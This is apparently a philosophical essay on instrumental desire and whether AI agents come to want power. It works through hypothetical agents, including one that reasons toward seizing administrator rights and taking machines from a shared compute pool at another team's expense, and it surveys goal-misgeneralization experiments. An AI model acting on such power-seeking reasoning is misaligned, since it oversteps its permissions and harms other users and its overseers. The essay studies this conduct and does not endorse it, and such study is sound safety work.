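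The reply about attention doesn't help much in an argument, because anyone considering the objection is attending to the connection. The last reply works for hunger but not for every case of this kind. Gertken and Kiesewetter, who write about reasons, designed examples to avoid it. In one, the president of a powerful country has a mild headache. A pill would cure it, and so would launching a nuclear missile that would kill the president and hundreds of thousands of other people at once. Freedom from pain is as plausible an example as any of something people want for its own sake. So if the president attends to the missile as a cure, Gregory's rule seems to require some desire to launch it, unless the president stops wanting to be rid of the headache. Gregory can still say that the desire should be tiny.

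Raz, Mark Schroeder and others make the corresponding claim about reasons. They say that there is a reason to launch the missile, but other reasons outweigh it so heavily that it sounds absurd to mention, since people who mention a reason usually imply that it matters to the decision. Gertken and Kiesewetter object that the reasons for saving a thousand valuable paintings far outweigh the reasons for saving one other painting, yet it sounds normal to say that there is a reason to save the one. And even if we announce beforehand that by "a reason" we don't mean one that matters to the decision, it still seems false that the headache is a reason to launch the missile.

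They propose that a reason for an end passes to any necessary means and to any necessary part of an optimal way of achieving the end. Beyond that, it gives you reason to take *some* means to the end, but not a reason for each particular means. They think this is enough to guide action. Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay, had decisive reason to eat from one of them, though no decisive reason to pick the left or the right, and eating from either would have satisfied that reason.

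Their argument is strong against principles about reasons but weaker against a rule about coherence. If the president has a reason to launch the missile, then something counts in favour of launching it. Gregory's rule implies only that the president's attitudes would fit together better if they included a faint desire to launch it, not that anything favours the launch.

Still, Gregory suggests borrowing from whichever account of how reasons pass from ends to means proves best. If that is Gertken and Kiesewetter's account, the corresponding rule would require an agent to want some means to its final ends, but would require it to want a particular means only if that means was necessary or part of an optimal plan. An agent that knew a good way to reach its goal without acquiring power could then attend to the usefulness of power and coherently not want any, provided that power would not improve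 on its plan. Gregory's own rule would still require at least a weak desire for power. The choice between the two rules therefore makes a practical difference here, although neither Gregory nor Gertken and Kiesewetter apply their principles to power.

### How strongly must the agent want the means?

A natural rule for strength is to multiply:

strength of the desire for M = strength of the final desire for E × confidence that M would bring about E.

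If your desire for an end E has strength 10 and you are 30 percent confident that a means M would bring it about, you should want M with strength 3. According to the 2007 blog post *Instrumental Rationality*, Smith used this idea against Raz, who had called instrumental rationality a myth. Raz thought that a teacher who cares about teaching well but can't be bothered to comment on essays shows the same weakness as one who can't be bothered to care about teaching well. Smith answered that agents have a distinctive capacity to "multiply out" their final desires and their confidence in the means, and that Raz hadn't addressed this capacity.

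Gregory finds the rule natural but does not commit to it, because some philosophers accept other attitudes to risk. Lara Buchak, for example, argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such a person might want a 50% chance of E less than half as much as they want E itself.

It is also unclear which probability to use. Bedke's article is about the weight of reasons, but the same problem arises here. In one of his examples, he wants to finish a paper, and has a 90 percent chance if he stays at home, 50 percent if he goes to the park and 10 percent if he goes to the cinema. If the end has a weight of 10, simply multiplying weight by probability gives staying at home 9, the park 5 and the cinema 1. Bedke objects that going to the cinema is the worst thing he could do for the paper, so it is odd to count it as a means. He prefers to measure how far each action raises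 the probability above that of the worst available option, which gives 8, 4 and 0. But the result then depends on which options are available. If he could also throw his laptop in a river and reduce his chances to zero, the cinema would score 1 again. Bedke admits to being torn, and calls simple multiplication a close second.

Kolodny's approach starts from the probability that an action will *help* to bring about the end, and Bedke tests it with a case about missile defence. An interceptor already in flight has a 50 percent chance of stopping an incoming warhead. You can fire a second, equally accurate interceptor, or send a pulse that has a 40 percent chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor arrives. The second interceptor raises the overall chance of success to 75 percent, and the pulse only to 70. But the second interceptor helps only if the first one misses, so its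 chance of helping is 25 percent, against 40 for the pulse. An agent that weighted each option by its chance of helping would therefore choose the pulse, even though firing the second interceptor gives a better overall chance of stopping the warhead. Bedke allows that Kolodny may mean "helping" broadly enough to avoid this result.

A means can also serve two ends at once. A food that is both tasty and healthy is more desirable than one that is only tasty, but two tastes that are pleasant separately can be revolting together. Gregory doesn't try to say when the strengths of the desires add up. This matters a lot for power, which is supposed to help with nearly everything. If the strengths did add up, an agent with many modest goals could want power strongly, even though no single goal required much of it.

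### Power at the end of a chain

Power seldom satisfies a final desire directly. An agent might want control over a budget to get money, money to buy machines, and machines to produce results. If it has little time to think, it has good reason to store some of these intermediate desires and reason from them, as the person shopping for lasagne does.

Suppose the research group's agent has stored the aim of getting priority in the pool, because priority brings more machines and more machines finish calculations sooner. One evening it works out that administrator rights would let it give itself priority, and it comes to want those rights. But transferring them takes the pool offline until noon, so that night's calculation would miss its deadline. Each step in the agent's reasoning is true, but it has made the same mistake as the person who takes the miserable job. Nobody in the debate about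 instrumental desire applies the ban on repeated transmission to power, but the ban fits this case. The agent wants power that doesn't serve its final goal, and Gregory's rule doesn't require it to want that power.

This differs from the request for twenty machines, which came from a desire that remained after the reason for it was gone. Here the agent still has every belief that the stored aim depended on, but it has not compared the last step with the first.

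Even a chain that does lead back to the final goal can produce too strong a desire. Suppose the final desire has strength 10 and four steps separate power from the goal, each with an 80 percent chance of working if the earlier ones do. If there is no other route, the chance that power will lead to the goal is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so by the natural rule the agent should want power with a strength of about 4. An agent that treated the nearest stored aim as a final goal of strength 10 would discount for only one step and want power with a strength of 8.

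Limited inference can therefore leave an agent wanting power too much as well as too little. With more time to think, the agent seeking administrator rights might notice the outage and stop wanting them. But an agent stores desires to avoid having to trace each one back to a final goal.

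## What if desire is a disposition to act?

The agent that wanted administrator rights came to want them by reasoning from one stored aim to the next. On both Smith's view and Gregory's, an agent doesn't want a means until it has combined its end with its belief about the means. The dispositional analysis of desire seems to make this step unnecessary. On this analysis, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and an agent might have such a disposition towards a means it has never thought about.

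### Stalnaker's definitions

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the analysis its standard form in his book *Inquiry* (1984), where he defined desire and belief as a pair:

- An agent desires that *P* if it is disposed to do what would tend to make *P* true, supposing its beliefs were true.
- An agent believes that *P* if it is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing *P* and its other beliefs were true.

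The clause about belief in the definition of desire accounts for mistakes. Mixing petrol with tonic won't get the woman a gin and tonic, but it would if the bottle held gin, as she thinks it does. The simplest action-based theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has no such clause. Both versions allow for desires that an agent doesn't act on. In the encyclopedia's example, Janet craves a yellow mango but has run out of mangoes and can't be bothered to go shopping. She would try to get one if it were more convenient.

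Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire each mention the other state, and it is hard to see how to avoid this. Someone who believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella, but only if they want to stay dry. Logical behaviourists such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel hoped to translate all talk about minds into talk about behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the project failed because of this interdependence. Stalnaker can accept it because his definitions describe how beliefs and desires together fit what an agent does.

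The trouble is that we can make almost any beliefs fit an agent's behaviour by adjusting the desires we attribute to it, as Stalnaker (2004) points out in *Lewis on Intentionality*. The overnight agent ran its job on the same machines until noon. Perhaps it wanted to meet the deadline but didn't know the pool would help, or it knew about the pool but didn't care about the deadline. We need something besides behaviour to decide between these descriptions, and Stalnaker favours looking at what causes an agent's beliefs. The overnight agent had read the program's notes and its list of permissions, which is a reason to credit it with beliefs about the pool even though it didn't act on them.

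A disposition to act may also not be enough for a desire. The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) relays an objection from the philosopher Graham Oddie about a man called Radioman. A demon has put a chip in his brain that makes him turn on every radio he believes he can. He has the disposition, but it sounds wrong to say he wants the radios on. The objection matters less for AI systems, because one with a blind compulsion to collect machines might take just as many as one that wanted them.

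### When the end requires the means

Suppose the overnight agent's notes now also include the fact that the calculation can't finish by morning without more machines, and its permissions now make clear that the pool is the only place to get any that night. Let E be the proposition that the calculation finishes by morning, and M the proposition that the agent gets machines from the pool.

1. The agent desires E, so it is disposed to act in ways that would bring about E in the worlds where its beliefs are true.
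2. In every one of those worlds where the agent brings about E, it also brings about M.
3. So the agent is disposed to act in ways that would bring about M in those worlds.
4. So the agent desires M.

This argument doesn't require the agent to notice or infer anything, because it uses the standard model of belief, in which agents are logically omniscient. Desire for an end therefore extends automatically to any means the agent believes necessary. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that when people pick up new beliefs by looking around them, their instrumental desires "change to cohere" with what they have learned. On the dispositional analysis, no separate change is needed, because an agent whose beliefs rule out every other way of finishing on time already wants the machines.

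The argument needs one restriction. John hopes that his wife survived the accident. Her surviving it implies that it happened, but John doesn't hope that it happened. According to van Rooy, in *Some analyses of pro-attitudes*, Stalnaker dealt with this by counting only the consequences that distinguish between the relevant alternatives. John already believes that the accident happened, so it is true in every possibility he is considering and he can't count as wanting it. The agent, however, might or might not get the machines, so the restriction doesn't rule out that it wants them.

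### Means that only help

Now suppose the agent could also meet the deadline by rewriting part of the program. Line 2 is then false, because in some of the worlds where the agent finishes on time, it takes no machines from the pool. The agent may be disposed to rewrite the program and have no disposition to take machines. It follows only that the agent wants to do one or the other.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a similar principle as a law of everyday psychology, and it has the same limit. If John wants it to rain, believes it won't rain unless he washes his car, and believes he can wash it, then other things being equal he will try to wash it. If John thought washing the car was merely one good way to bring on rain, the principle would give no reason to expect him to try.

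Power is usually helpful rather than necessary. Omohundro's chess robot could win many games without robbing a bank. But if its goal is to win as many as possible, and its beliefs imply that it would win fewer without the money, then the money is necessary for that goal. Whether the argument applies to power therefore depends a good deal on whether the agent is trying to do something well enough or as well as possible.

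An analysis based on preference can cover means that merely help. Van Rooy, who studies what sentences with "wants" mean, considers one that uses Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the worlds where it is true, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. An agent wants a proposition to be true if its desirability is higher than the same weighted average over all the worlds the agent considers possible.

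Suppose finishing by morning is worth 10 and not finishing is worth nothing. The agent's chance of finishing is 90 percent if it takes machines from the pool and 50 percent if it doesn't, and it is 20 percent likely to take them. Taking the machines has a desirability of 9, which is above the overall average of (0.2 × 9) + (0.8 × 5) = 5.8, so the agent counts as wanting the machines. Again, it has performed no inference, because coherent probabilities already include the connection between taking the machines and finishing. But this is a weaker kind of wanting than Stalnaker's, since the agent might have a better plan and no disposition to take the machines.

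### The other team's job

The agent knows that if it takes machines from the pool, another team's job will be late. In every world compatible with its beliefs where it finishes by morning, it has also delayed the other team. If we replace M with the delay, the argument shows that the agent wants to delay the other team.

The philosopher Michael Bratman described a case of this kind in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Two pilots both want to help win a war. One, the terror bomber, plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it so that the terrified enemy will surrender. The other, the strategic bomber, plans to bomb a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. Bratman argued that only the terror bomber intends to kill the children. If they moved to another building, he would have to find out where, whereas the strategic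 bomber could keep to his plan. But both pilots believe that the children will die if their plan succeeds, so the dispositional analysis implies that both want them to die.

Stalnaker's restriction doesn't help here. Whether the children die and whether the other team's job is late both depend on what the agent does, so both consequences distinguish between the relevant alternatives.

The usual diagnosis is that a person can want one thing, believe that it will bring another with it, and not want the other. In technical terms, desire is not closed under believed consequence. The linguist Irene Heim's 1992 account has this result. As van Rooy presents it, someone wants A if, for each situation they think possible, the most similar situation with A is at least as good as the most similar situation without A.

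Suppose the agent slightly dislikes delaying other people, and thinks that three things could happen:

| What happens | Calculation finishes by morning | Other job is late | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the machines | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| The agent leaves the pool alone | No | No | 0 |
| A power cut shuts down the pool | No | Yes | −1 |

On Heim's account, the agent wants the calculation to finish and wants the machines, because finishing is better than either of the alternatives. But it doesn't want the other job to be late. The situation most similar to the power cut but without a delay is the one where the agent leaves the pool alone, and that is slightly better than the power cut. So the account distinguishes the means from the side effect.

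However, the account is very demanding. Van Rooy's example is a German general who can attack France through Belgium or directly across the border. If the French expect only a direct attack, going through Belgium means an easy victory and going direct means defeat. If they have prepared for both, going direct is a little better. Heim's account implies that the general doesn't want to go through Belgium, because that route isn't better in both cases. Yet it clearly seems the sensible choice when the two cases are equally likely. Jeffrey's averages give the right answer, and van Rooy tentatively prefers them for cases like this one. But they again make the side effect something the agent wants. If the power cut has a probability of 10 percent and the other two outcomes 45 percent each, a delay has a desirability of about 7.2, well above the overall average of just under 4, so the agent counts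 as wanting it.

Heim's account also distinguishes wanting the machines from wanting the delay only because the agent thinks a power cut is possible. Suppose the agent were sure that the other job would be late if and only if the agent took the machines. Then, among the worlds the agent considers possible, those where it takes the machines would be exactly those where the job is late, and no analysis based only on those worlds could treat one as wanted and the other as unwanted.

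A natural remedy is to ask what the agent would do if its beliefs changed, as Bratman does with his pilots. If the other team's job finished early, the overnight agent would not look for a different job to delay. But if it came to believe that extra machines wouldn't speed up the calculation, it wouldn't look for machines either. If we let all its beliefs vary, only its final desires remain. To count the machines, but not the delay, as something the agent desires, we have to hold fixed its belief that the machines would help and vary the rest.

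This means the argument needs the means-end belief after all. In the standard model, the agent could have that belief without drawing any inference, so transmission might still be automatic. But a disposition to bring about the end no longer determines what the agent wants as a means.

### Fresh milk

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, raise a different problem about desires and dispositions. Millie says she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the fridge is spoiled, and she doesn't drink it, although nothing is stopping her. If drinking milk in any way would satisfy her desire, she should be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but she isn't. Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude that her desire is "ways-specific", meaning that only drinking milk in certain ways would satisfy it.

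One might reply that Millie spoke loosely and really wants only fresh milk. Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris, does speak loosely when she tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris, and she would have to take it back if someone pressed her. Millie wouldn't have to take back what she said, because she wants milk as well as fresh milk.

The proposal removes the agent's wish to delay the other team only if it also removes its disposition to take the machines. Suppose the agent's desire to finish by morning is ways-specific too, and finishing at another team's expense wouldn't satisfy it. Then the agent believes there is no acceptable way to finish on time, so it has no disposition to take the machines. If finishing at the other team's expense is acceptable to it, the original argument still applies, and the agent wants both the machines and the delay. We could add that it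 wants the delay only in the way that comes with finishing on time. That is less alarming than wanting the delay however it comes about, but the agent's desire for the machines is limited in the same way, since they are no use to it if the calculation doesn't finish.

The proposal is more useful for describing the considerate agent, which left the pool alone for the sake of other people's jobs. If it wants the machines but other desires outweigh that one, it is like Portia, another of Grant and Phillips-Brown's characters, who wants a Porsche but doesn't buy one because she also wants to avoid financial ruin. Portia would buy the car if she became rich enough, and an agent like her might take the machines if the deadline became important enough. But the considerate agent may be more like Millie. It would then leave the machines alone even if the deadline became that important, because its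 desire to finish never extended to finishing at other people's expense.

### Two fragments

On the first night, the overnight agent left the pool alone, though nobody was stopping it and it had no scruples about other people's jobs. If it had been disposed to get the machines, it would surely have done so. According to the argument about necessary means, it either didn't want to finish by morning or didn't have the beliefs we gave it. Neither seems right, because it worked on the calculation all night and would have answered questions about the pool correctly.

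The most popular solution is that the agent's beliefs are fragmented, so that different fragments guide it in different situations. A conclusion that follows from premises in two different fragments may then belong to neither. Lewis gives an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed all three things together, because no single fragment of his beliefs contained them all. When he put them together, he revised his beliefs and concluded that both ran northeast-southwest.

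Lewis's beliefs were inconsistent, but consistent beliefs can be fragmented too. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with the name. You can't predict both answers from a list of Jack's beliefs. Elga and Rayo instead propose an "access table", which lists the situations in which an agent makes choices and the information available to the agent in each.

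The overnight agent might have two fragments. One guides it when it plans the calculation, and includes the fact that it can't finish by morning without more machines. The other guides it when it deals with permissions, and includes the fact that the pool is the only source of machines. Now apply the argument about necessary means to each fragment separately:

- *Planning*: in every world where the calculation finishes by morning, the agent has more machines. But in some of these worlds they come from somewhere other than the pool. So the agent wants more machines, though not the ones in the pool.
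- *Permissions*: in every world where the agent gets more machines, they come from the pool. But in some worlds the calculation finishes by morning without them. So the agent doesn't want machines at all for the sake of the deadline.

Only someone who combined the two fragments could conclude that the agent wants the machines in the pool, and neither fragment leads the agent to act on that combination. Transmission is automatic within a fragment but blocked between fragments.

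It is fair to ask why the agent doesn't at least try the pool while it is planning, since nothing in the planning fragment rules out that the pool would supply machines. The answer depends on probabilities. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give each row of the table its own probabilities and say that an agent should do what is best by the row that applies. For the overnight agent, the rows might look like this:

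| What the agent is doing | More machines would meet the deadline | A request to the pool would bring machines | A request would meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the calculation | 95% | 2% | about 2% |
| Dealing with permissions | 2% | 99% | about 2% |
| Both at once | 95% | 99% | about 94% |

If meeting the deadline is worth 10 and avoiding the time and trouble of a request is worth 0.5, the agent has no reason to make a request in either of the first two rows, where it is worth only about 0.2. In the third row a request is worth 9.4. The agent would make it at once in that row, but doesn't reach that row on the first night.

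It may seem odd to say that an agent that knows about the pool thinks, while planning, that a request would almost certainly fail. Answering a similar objection, Elga and Rayo say that a low probability in one row doesn't amount to doubt, because what an agent believes depends on the whole table. In their example, a person stuck on a crossword clue for an English word ending in "mt" knows that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it, but can't use that knowledge to fill in the blanks.

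Fragments also help explain the second night, when the agent told a user that the pool would speed up its calculation and then went back to work. The agent had the whole connection in one fragment, but not in the fragment that guided its planning. Smith could then say, with less circularity, that an end and a belief are suitably related when both are available in the situation where the agent has to choose.

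On this picture, reasoning consists largely of bringing information from one row to another. Elga and Rayo treat thinking as an act an agent can choose, and judge it by its expected benefits like any other. The planning fragment might therefore support spending a few minutes looking for extra machines, even though it assigns the pool a very low probability. An agent that knows it tends to overlook things has even more reason to look.

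### Which fragment is active?

We can say that the fragment containing a belief was active whenever an agent does something the belief would explain, and inactive whenever it doesn't. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that this makes the theory trivial unless we have some independent way to tell which fragment is active. A fragment seems to be active just when it guides what the agent does. So saying that an agent acts on a belief when the belief's fragment is active amounts to saying that it acts on the belief when it acts on the belief.

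Norby thinks we could do better by studying what brings a memory to mind. Someone who can't think of the capital of Oregon may remember it when shown the letters "Sal". Once we know which cues work, he argues, we can predict behaviour from them and no longer need fragments. The abstract of *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* presents a similar point as a dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions, fragmentation merely restates what it is supposed to explain. If beliefs are stored representations, the explanation lies in how the mind accesses them. Stalnaker treats beliefs as dispositions, so the first objection applies to his analysis.

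Elga and Rayo answer that an access table should account for as many of an agent's rational dispositions as possible while still describing them systematically. A table with a new row for every occasion would explain nothing, but a two-row table that correctly describes hundreds of nights captures a pattern, whatever is going on inside the agent. This seems a good answer to the charge of triviality, but the theorist still has to choose the rows before seeing how the agent behaves.

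The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that beliefs are sometimes fragmented but thinks this explanation should be a last resort. In his 2004 blog post *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, he says it applies only when some of an agent's actions make best sense if it has a belief, others make best sense if it lacks that belief, and a change of mind doesn't explain the difference. He also doubts that fragmentation accounts for most failures of inference. A poor chess player who makes a bad move usually has the rules and the position of the pieces in mind at the same time, which together imply that another move was better. In a later post, *Logical omniscience*, he adds that people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, which the fragmentation models he knows don't explain. The article *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also distinguishes fragmentation from a rival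 approach, which attributes failures of inference to how a thinker processes its representations.

The overnight agent had only two facts to combine, so the idea of fragments fits its case fairly well. The reasoning that leads from winning chess games to robbing a bank is much longer. A robot could have every relevant fact in view and still not complete that reasoning, so putting the facts side by side might not be enough to make it want to rob the bank.

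If we can explain any missing desire by saying that the right fragment was inactive, we can't learn whether an agent would want power in other circumstances from seeing it leave power alone. To make a testable claim, we have to name those circumstances in advance. For example, we might predict that the overnight agent will request machines if somebody copies its list of permissions into the notes for the calculation. Researchers have run roughly similar tests on language models to find out whether the models combine facts they learned separately. If the agent had both facts in front of it and still left the pool alone, we would need another explanation, such as that it failed to reason from them or cared about the other team's job.

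## Does a model that misses the usefulness of power lack the desire for it?

We could stipulate what the overnight agent believes and wants, but with a real language model we first need some reason to think that it has beliefs or desires.

One reason comes from interpretationism, a view that goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system needn't be conscious, and no particular part of it has to correspond to each belief. They argue that if interpretationism is right, there is evidence that language models have all three. On the rival view they discuss, a language model is more like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people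 have written and has no aims. That view doesn't easily explain how models can make up a name for a new thing, since nobody had used the name for that thing before.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are less sure. They think language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models act steadily enough to have desires. Coding agents are good evidence that they do, because these agents split a job into subgoals, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. But their goals come from a user's prompt, and a small change of wording can change what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own desires. That would be enough here, because the question is what an agent wants during a particular job, wherever its goal came from.

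*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes more confidently that a wide range of theories allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because it requires an internal organization more like ours. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models can't plausibly have the intentions needed to mean anything by their words.

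The evidence is better for beliefs than for desires. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model sixteen questions about every case, such as whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

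*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether models would change the quality of their work to bring about outcomes they had said they preferred. They didn't, although they did change it when the prompt urged them to try hard, gave them a role to play or hinted at harm. Another problem, described in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), is that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. With an animal, we can guess that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and work out its beliefs from there.

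None of this settles whether language models really have desires, but we can still ask what they act as if they wanted.

### Four agents that leave the machines alone

A model might leave power or resources alone for very different reasons. Imagine four agents, none of which takes machines from the shared pool:

- The *uninformed* agent wants its calculation done by morning but has never heard of the pool.
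- The *overnight* agent has the same goal and all the facts it needs, but hasn't put them together.
- The *considerate* agent has put them together, but leaves the pool alone because other people's jobs are running there.
- The *indifferent* agent knows all about the pool but has no deadline. It wants only to keep an accurate log of the calculation, and extra machines wouldn't make the log more accurate.

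Omohundro might doubt that many agents are indifferent, since an agent that cares about accuracy could use another machine to check its work. But a goal can be so modest that extra machines would not help achieve it.

The table shows whether each agent wants the machines in the pool, according to the views discussed so far and one more. The additional view is that an agent implicitly wants whatever it would want after a moment's reflection.

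| View of desire | Uninformed | Overnight | Considerate | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: an end and a means-end belief, suitably related | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gregory: a further state of mind | No | No | Yes, if it has formed that state | No |
| Stalnaker, with all beliefs combined | No | Yes, if it believes the machines are necessary | Usually | No |
| Stalnaker, with fragmented beliefs | No | No | Usually | No |
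| Implicit desire | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The main disagreement is about the overnight agent. The word "usually" leaves open the possibility that the considerate agent is like Millie, who wanted milk but not spoiled milk. If so, the agent has no desire for the machines that needs to be outweighed.

An engineer could tell the four agents apart without choosing a theory of desire. The uninformed agent might take machines once somebody told it about the pool, while the overnight agent would only need a chance to connect what it already knows. The considerate agent might take them on a night when the pool was idle. The indifferent agent would leave them alone in all these cases, unless somebody gave it a new goal.

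### Did the overnight agent want the machines all along?

You have probably never thought about whether you want the brakes to work in the next taxi you take, but it would be odd to say that you don't. Similarly, most people believe that the Eiffel Tower is heavier than a teaspoon, though few have ever considered it. If people can want and believe things they have never thought about, perhaps the overnight agent wanted the machines in the pool, and reflection would only have made it aware of this.

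But your wish for working brakes can affect what you do before you reflect on it. If the taxi's brakes began to fail, you would be alarmed at once, without having to work out why brakes matter. The overnight agent's supposed wish for the machines had no effect on what it did all night. If someone had closed the pool at two in the morning, the agent would have carried on as before.

Philosophers often distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when not thinking about them, from occurrent ones, which are in use. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model stores dispositional representations in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, while occurrent ones appear in its internal activity as it responds to a prompt. A desire could presumably be stored in the same way and be real even when inactive. But the overnight agent had stored only what it needed to form a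 desire, which isn't the same as having one, just as someone who would want water after running a mile may not want any now.

A defender of implicit desires can reply that running changes the body, whereas thinking only draws out what is already in the mind. This is partly right, but thinking can also lead to a different conclusion. Once the overnight agent thought of the pool of machines, it might think of the other people using it and decide to leave the machines alone.

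A model may also reach different conclusions on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had produced. The cases concerned kidney disease, werewolves and experiments, but a model's beliefs about how to achieve its ends could vary in the same way. If they do, there may be no single answer to what a model would want after a moment's reflection, only a probability that it would come to want the machines.

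Still, people responsible for an agent have good reason to care what it would want on reflection, because an agent that would try to get the machines as soon as anyone mentioned the pool isn't much safer than one already trying to get them.

I think it is clearest to say that the overnight agent doesn't want the machines in the pool, but would probably want them if it thought for a moment. Its current desires help predict how it will spend the night if nothing interrupts it, while the desires it would have after reasoning help predict how it will respond to a question, a longer time limit or an instruction to plan more carefully. Similarly, a model that has missed the usefulness of power for its goals lacks an instrumental desire for it, but we can infer little from this about how long it will lack that desire.

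### How short must the missing step be?

If an implicit desire can depend on any amount of reasoning, agents implicitly want every means that follows from their beliefs, and we are again treating them as logically omniscient. A beginner who wants to win at chess would implicitly want to play a winning move that grandmasters have overlooked. Defenders of implicit desire therefore speak of a *moment's* reflection, but no particular number of reasoning steps marks where a moment ends.

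Suppose an agent that has found the earlier steps in a chain of reasoning has a 90 percent chance of finding the next one. It then has about a 35 percent chance of completing a chain of ten steps and about a 4 percent chance of completing one of thirty. Giving these probabilities is more useful than saying that the agent implicitly wants a means one step away but not one thirty steps away, because any cutoff between the two would be arbitrary. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the number of steps is only a rough guide to the probability.

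The kind of help the agent gets also matters. Asking whether it could finish sooner gives the agent a reason to search for a means, while an operator who asks whether machines from the pool would help has already done most of the searching. When we say that a model would want power on reflection, we should therefore specify how much reflection and what prompt it would take. A model that comes to want power after an open question about its plans is much closer to seeking it than one that does so only after somebody explains the whole argument.

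### An agent that collects keys

An agent can also pursue a resource without having inferred that it is useful, if training rewarded behaviour that happened to involve acquiring it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example from a game in which an agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. The agent picks up a key by reaching it and uses it up by opening a chest. It gets a reward for each chest it opens and none for keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

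The agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were now useless and collecting them wasted time. Occasionally it started trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen, and it kept trying for the rest of the game.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys partly because keys guided it more often than chests did. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but left them caring more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. They also cite earlier work that found that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better at the real goal if they train on a substitute for it. An agent that values keys for their own sake doesn't have to work out each time what they are for.

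*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why training may fail to correct a substitute goal. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each training situation, and pursuing the substitute goal scores as well as pursuing the real one in 99 percent of them. Even if the agent scores 0 in the other 1 percent, its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore leave the substitute goal in place. The paper proposes training more on situations where the agent's score is furthest below the best it could have achieved, since these include situations where pursuing the substitute goal scores worse than pursuing the real one.

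*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes another game, in which agents had to collect apples and avoid monsters. Agents could also pick up shields, and when a monster ran into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield were destroyed. In 200-step games, agents trained only on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Agents trained on 100-step games had encountered situations with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

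Thorstad accepts that a simple agent may come to value keys for themselves, but doubts that a language model would, because it has learned from text about nearly everything people know. He asked GPT-4o about collecting keys and ignoring chests, and its answer was that this would be counterproductive. But an agent can explain what is useful and fail to act on it, as the overnight agent did on the second night. Thorstad's broader point, that varied training makes such mistakes less likely, has better support. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents trained with a coin always at the end of the level still ran there when the coin was somewhere else. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

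### Instrumental desire, final desire or habit?

Langosco and colleagues call the keys an instrumental goal because they are useful only for opening chests. This describes what keys do in the game, not why the agent collected them. To have an instrumental desire for keys, the agent would have to want them because it believed they would help it open chests. But it kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. Perhaps it had this belief and never noticed that it had enough keys. The simpler explanation is that it pursued keys without any thought of chests.

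Thorstad describes the agent as having an intrinsic goal of collecting keys, which would be a final desire. The agent reached keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't just repeating a fixed series of moves. But it may only have had a habit of heading for anything that looked like a key. It also chased the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which could support either account, since an agent that valued keys might mistake a picture for a real one.

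Langosco and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from behaviour that follows a fixed pattern. They compare how probable the agent's route would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a simple rule. In a small grid, the calculated probability of pursuing a goal was close to 100 percent for an agent that reliably went to where its target used to be, but only about 7 percent for one that had memorized a route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and even with a clear result we would not know whether the agent wanted its target for its own sake or for something else.

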